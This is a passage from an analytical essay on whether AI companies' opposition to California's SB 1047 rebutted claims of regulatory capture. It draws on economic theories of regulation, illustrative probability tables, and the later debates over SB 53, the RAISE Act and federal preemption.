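He was right about the contradiction, but Newsom was not the first to make the argument. The trade groups had complained in their first letter that the bill would miss the dangers of small models, and in September they told Newsom that less costly models could develop "unchecked". They probably did not want California to regulate those models, since they were asking for no bill at all that year. Newsom's veto message made the same point three weeks after their September letter. He may have taken it from them, but the timing does not prove it.

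Supporters believed instead that investors and donors had persuaded the governor. Alexander, relying on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, named the investor Ron Conway as the most likely influence. He wrote that Conway had given $200,000 to the 2021 campaign against recalling Newsom and had "apparently" lobbied against SB 1047. He also mentioned Reid Hoffman, another investor, and Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator. Consumer Watchdog cited a report that Andreessen Horowitz had hired Axiom Advisors to lobby against the bill. Newsom had attended the birthday dinner of Axiom's head, Jason Kinney, during the pandemic, in breach of the state's guidelines. Axiom said that Kinney had kept his work for Newsom separate from its clients.

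The registered lobbying is on record, and public records could confirm the claims about the donation and the hiring. It is an inference that any of this changed Newsom's decision, and Alexander admitted that he did not fully understand why Conway cared about the bill. Newsom also had political reasons to hesitate. Eight of California's Democratic members of Congress had written to him urging a veto, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, had called the bill "ill-informed". He had warned at an AI symposium in May that the state could end up in a perilous position if it chased "a shiny object", so his doubts predated the final lobbying campaign.

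Senator Scott Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. But the people Alexander suspected were mostly investors, and investors in startups can have different interests from Google or Meta. The two groups were not fully separate, though. Lovely pointed out that Andreessen Horowitz, which said it was defending "little tech", had invested in OpenAI, and that its co-founder Marc Andreessen sat on Meta's board.

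## Whether a company's opposition disproves capture

Alexander and Mowshowitz judged the charge of regulatory capture partly by who opposed SB 1047. Economists have studied since the 1970s why companies welcome some regulations and resist others. Their research supports using companies' opposition to judge the motive claim, but gives much less support for using it to judge the effect claim.

### Why companies sometimes want regulation

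George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which the state designs and runs mainly for the industry's benefit. He proposed that any industry with enough political power will try to keep new competitors out. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not let in any new trunk carriers since its creation in 1938. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck's load to 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but to 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railways.

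Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. He also allowed for rules that an industry hates, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, though he considered them exceptional. An essay in ProMarket fifty years later said that he "overclaims" on this point. He also noticed that politics often favours small firms. In 1959 the smallest American oil refiners received import quotas worth 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, while the largest received 3.8%. SB 1047 exempted small developers and required no licence, so it looks more like those quotas than like the airline board.

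Bruce Yandle began reviewing proposed federal rules as a government economist in 1976, and was surprised to find that companies did not always object to the expensive ones. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he recalled that some companies were afraid he would get rid of those rules. The title refers to two groups that support laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on principle, and bootleggers support them because they sell more when the legal shops are shut. SB 1047 plainly had its Baptists, the nonprofits that sponsored it, but the motive claim also needs a bootlegger, someone who supported the bill because they stood to profit from it.

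Bartel and Thomas (1985), in *Predation through Regulation*, called it "a common error" to presume that all firms oppose safety rules because the rules raise their costs. Lovely's remark that no firm wants more liability resembles this error. A firm can gain if its competitors' costs rise more than its own. Bartel and Thomas compared profits and wages across American manufacturing industries from 1974 to 1978 with the burden of workplace safety and pollution rules. They concluded that large, unionised firms in the North and Midwest gained at the expense of small, non-union firms in the South and West. Large plants could spread the cost of compliance over more output, and safety inspectors were tougher on small firms. The data were industry averages, so Bartel and Thomas inferred the gain to large firms by comparing industries and did not measure individual firms' profits.

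A rule can burden small companies more than large ones and still protect the public. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Established drug companies can more easily afford to prove that a new medicine is safe and effective than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer, led many smaller banks to leave the business. Large banks had lobbied against parts of that law, so their opposition was a misleading guide to its effect on small banks.

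### A rule that both firms would oppose

Suppose an incumbent and a smaller rival face a new safety rule. The figures are invented.

| | Incumbent | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before the rule | 100 | 10 |
| Cost of complying | −8 | −5 |
| Profit from customers who switch | +3 | −3 |
| Profit after the rule | 95 | 2 |
| Share of total profit before | 91% | 9% |
| Share of total profit after | 98% | 2% |

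The incumbent sincerely opposes the rule because it loses 5, but the effect claim is still true because the rule has nearly wiped out its rival. If complying had cost the incumbent only 2, the 3 it won from its rival would have left it with 101, and it would have had a reason to lobby for the rule. A company favours a burdensome rule when the business it wins from rivals is worth more than the cost of complying.

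Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, analysed a dominant firm surrounded by many small ones, and noted that a compulsory product standard might exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. Such a firm gains if the rule raises the price it can charge for its current output by more than it raises its average cost. They express the condition as:

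ΔAC ÷ ΔMC < 1 ÷ (1 + ε ÷ ((1 − σ) × εₛ))

Here ΔAC is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost, ΔMC is the rise in what it costs the small firms to produce one more unit, and σ is the dominant firm's market share. The elasticity ε measures how sharply customers cut their purchases when the price rises, and εₛ measures how sharply the small firms expand their output. If both elasticities are 1, a firm with half the market gains as long as its costs rise by less than a third as much as the small firms' costs. A firm with 90% of the market gains only if its costs rise by less than an eleventh as much, because it has little business left to win. The more dominant a company is, the less likely it is to welcome a costly rule, even one that would drive its competitors out of business.

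The example leaves out future profits. An incumbent might accept a loss of 5 this year if it expected to raise prices once its rival had gone, so its opposition is still some evidence that it didn't expect such a gain. The example is also not evidence about SB 1047 itself, which exempted most small firms from its duties.

### How much opposition should count

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 bills like SB 1047, the motive claim is true of 300. A large company publicly opposes only 30 of those (10%), because companies seldom campaign against their own bills, but it opposes 490 of the other 700 (70%). The motive claim is therefore true of 30 of the 520 bills the company opposes, or about 6%.

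For the effect claim, one number changes. Suppose the company opposes half of the 300 bills that would strengthen it against small firms, because many of them would also reduce its profits. The effect claim is then true of 150 of the 640 bills it opposes, or about 23%.

| Claim | Probability at the start | Chance of opposition if true | Chance of opposition if false | Probability if the company opposes | Probability if it does not |
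|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | 30% | 10% | 70% | 6% | 56% |
| Effect | 30% | 50% | 70% | 23% | 42% |

These percentages are illustrative, and a reader can dispute any of them. The result depends most on how differently the company would behave if the claim were true. If it would oppose 70% of bills either way, its opposition isn't evidence for or against the claim, and the probability stays at 30%.

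Three companies opposed SB 1047. If each had decided independently, the same numbers would reduce the probability of the motive claim to about 0.1% and that of the effect claim to about 14%. But the companies shared trade associations and arguments, so their opposition should count for less than three separate pieces of evidence. Companies can also oppose a bill to bargain over its terms. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)*, a survey of public statements, lists Google's registered position as "Oppose Unless Amended" and Meta's as only "Concerns".

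In *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, the law professor Lawrence Lessig (2024) concluded that leading AI companies opposed SB 1047 because they wanted safety to remain optional. The companies said they already had safety protocols, and the bill would have required them to follow those protocols, with auditors and protected whistleblowers to expose violations. If Lessig was right, they would have fought the bill whether or not it harmed small competitors, so their opposition is weak evidence about its effect on those competitors.

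Alexander also cited share prices, which don't depend on what anyone said. In Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, he noted that Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft shares rose by about 0.5% on average after the veto, the same as the Nasdaq index. A prediction market had given the bill a 33% chance of becoming law the day before, so he reasoned that the veto should have moved prices by a third of whatever damage investors expected from the bill. He argued that Nvidia's shares should have moved even if the bill hurt only startups, because startups buy its chips.

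This is good evidence against a large effect on those four companies, but it could not have revealed a small one. Alphabet was worth about $2 trillion, so a gain or loss of $1 billion would have moved its shares by 0.05%. Dozens of startups could have closed without noticeably changing Nvidia's share price. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares.

### What critics answered

None of the bill's prominent critics appears to have directly answered the supporters' argument after the companies published their letters in August 2024. The most direct reply came from an unnamed reader in the comments on Astral Codex Ten after the veto. The reader called the companies' opposition "a data point" but said the companies might already have felt safe from startups, because of the data and money needed for training, and might have thought the regulation cost too much for too little benefit.

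That is a sound objection to the word "disproved". It also weakens the effect claim, because if startups could not have competed with OpenAI anyway, the bill would have taken little from them.

One opponent of the bill accused Anthropic of being behind it and called for a boycott, in a post that more than 600,000 people saw. Mowshowitz said he knew the accusation to be false. Anthropic did influence the text. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* attributes the most significant amendment to Anthropic's request to stop the Attorney General from suing before harm had occurred or was imminent. But that change weakened enforcement against Google and OpenAI as much as against Anthropic, and a company trying to raise its rivals' costs would have asked for stricter enforcement.

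A more plausible version of the accusation would resemble Bartel and Thomas's account of unionised firms, which already had safer workplaces and benefited when the law made non-union competitors catch up. Anthropic had already written a safety policy, so a mandate might have cost it less than it would have cost a company without one. But some of the companies with the most catching up to do would have been at least as large as Anthropic. That would be an advantage over other incumbents, whereas critics said the bill would crush startups.

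Dean Ball, a policy writer who later advised the White House on AI, blamed the safety movement. In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, published before the final vote, he listed Big Tech among the bill's opponents and said the Center for AI Safety had drafted it "in all but name". The centre had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, a funder associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources and takes extinction risk seriously. Ball added that Hendrycks had co-founded a startup that might have sold compliance services under the bill and, after press coverage, had announced that he would divest. An earlier essay in From the New World warned that California risked becoming "captured to an extreme ideology" backed by rich donors.

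These critics had good evidence that safety groups influenced the bill, but calling this regulatory capture changes what the term means. The Center for AI Safety was not a company that SB 1047 would have regulated. It is fair to complain that lawmakers may listen too much to a small, well-funded group, but that does not support the claim that the bill served OpenAI or Google. Hendrycks's startup, the nearest thing to a bootlegger in Ball's account, was not a large AI developer.

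Ball also expected capture to come later. In a discussion on his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he called it "quite likely" because AI companies' fees would have paid the staff of the planned Frontier Model Division. The companies' opposition in 2024 has little bearing on that prediction, though the August amendments removed both the division and the fees. One supporter of the bill told him they already expected regulatory capture and wanted the bill anyway.

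Large companies might also have opposed SB 1047 because they wanted a federal regime that suited them better, and they did say they preferred national rules. But The Nation reported in August 2024 that trade associations were asking California to wait for national standards while Republicans were promising to repeal the executive order behind those standards. In 2025, OpenAI, Google and Meta supported a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Google also wanted a light federal framework, but the survey of company positions found that companies other than Anthropic would accept a moratorium without an adequate framework. This looks more like a preference for fewer rules than a plan to keep startups out.

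Avoiding regulation can be capture too. Wei, Ezell and colleagues define capture in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) as industry influence that produces an outcome against the public interest, which can include weak rules or none. They interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions in early 2024, and most of the experts feared that capture would lead to too little regulation. On that definition, the companies' campaign against SB 1047 could itself have been an attempt at capture, if the bill was good for the public. Because of that condition, the argument doesn't support critics who said the bill was a gift to Big Tech.

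### Applying the same test to support

If a company's opposition makes capture less likely, its support makes capture more likely. With the illustrative numbers, the probability of the motive claim rises from 30% to 56% when a company does not oppose a bill, and the probability of the effect claim rises to 42%. To be consistent, supporters of SB 1047 who counted OpenAI's opposition in the bill's favour would have had to count its support against the bill if the company had supported it.

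Mowshowitz applied the same test to a company's support for a bill when he listed capture among OpenAI's possible reasons for supporting AB 3211. He thought the company might also be trying to prevent other bills or might believe in this one, though he doubted that belief was the main reason. The original version of AB 3211 would have required developers of existing systems to provide a detector that was 99% accurate, and OpenAI rated its own watermarking tool 99.9% effective.

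Mowshowitz's suspicion fits the earlier version of AB 3211 better than the amended one. OpenAI's tool marked text, but the amended bill covered only images, audio and video, and it let companies use other firms' detection tools. He could not tell whether OpenAI had offered its support before or after those changes.

Alexander was less even-handed. He counted xAI and Anthropic among SB 1047's supporters but did not ask whether either stood to gain. Some of his readers suggested that Musk wanted to slow down competitors who were ahead of him. Others replied that Musk had worried about AI for years. The bill would have covered xAI as well, so his support does not settle whether he stood to gain.

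Bills in 2025 provide another comparison. SB 53, also by Wiener, required large developers to publish and follow their safety policies, and protected whistleblowers. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, it left out SB 1047's liability for catastrophic harm, and lawmakers removed a requirement for outside audits. They also raised the annual revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Newsom signed the bill that September. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also sought to regulate the most advanced models. Below are the positions companies had made public by September 2025.

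| Company | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Federal law overriding state AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | No position recorded | Supported |
| Google | No position recorded | Trade groups opposed it | Supported, with a light federal framework |
| Meta | Called it a step in the right direction after it passed the legislature | Trade groups opposed it | Supported |
| Anthropic | Supported | Its policy chief criticised it | Opposed |

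Meta's milder reaction to SB 53 fits Lovely's view that companies had objected to liability, but OpenAI opposed SB 53 even though it lacked SB 1047's liability for catastrophic harm. On 11 August 2025, while the bill still required outside audits from 2030, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's requirements if they signed a European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, suspected that OpenAI mainly wanted to "make the number of bills go down". If a company opposes a rule as light as SB 53, its opposition to a heavier one is little evidence about competition.

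Anthropic's support brought the capture charge back. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist serving as the White House's AI adviser, accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that Sacks also called the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting startups. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. Amodei also rejected the accusation. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Hoffman had defended the company, a year after Alexander named him among SB 1047's influential opponents.

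Sacks had better grounds for suspicion than those who accused OpenAI of wanting SB 1047, because Anthropic did support SB 53. But his description of Anthropic as "principally responsible" is hard to reconcile with Clark's criticism of the RAISE Act, and he still had to explain how SB 53 would hurt startups. A company with less than $500 million in annual revenue did not count as a large developer, and most large developers were already publishing much of what the bill required. If SB 53 gave Anthropic any advantage, it was over competitors the size of OpenAI, Google and Meta.
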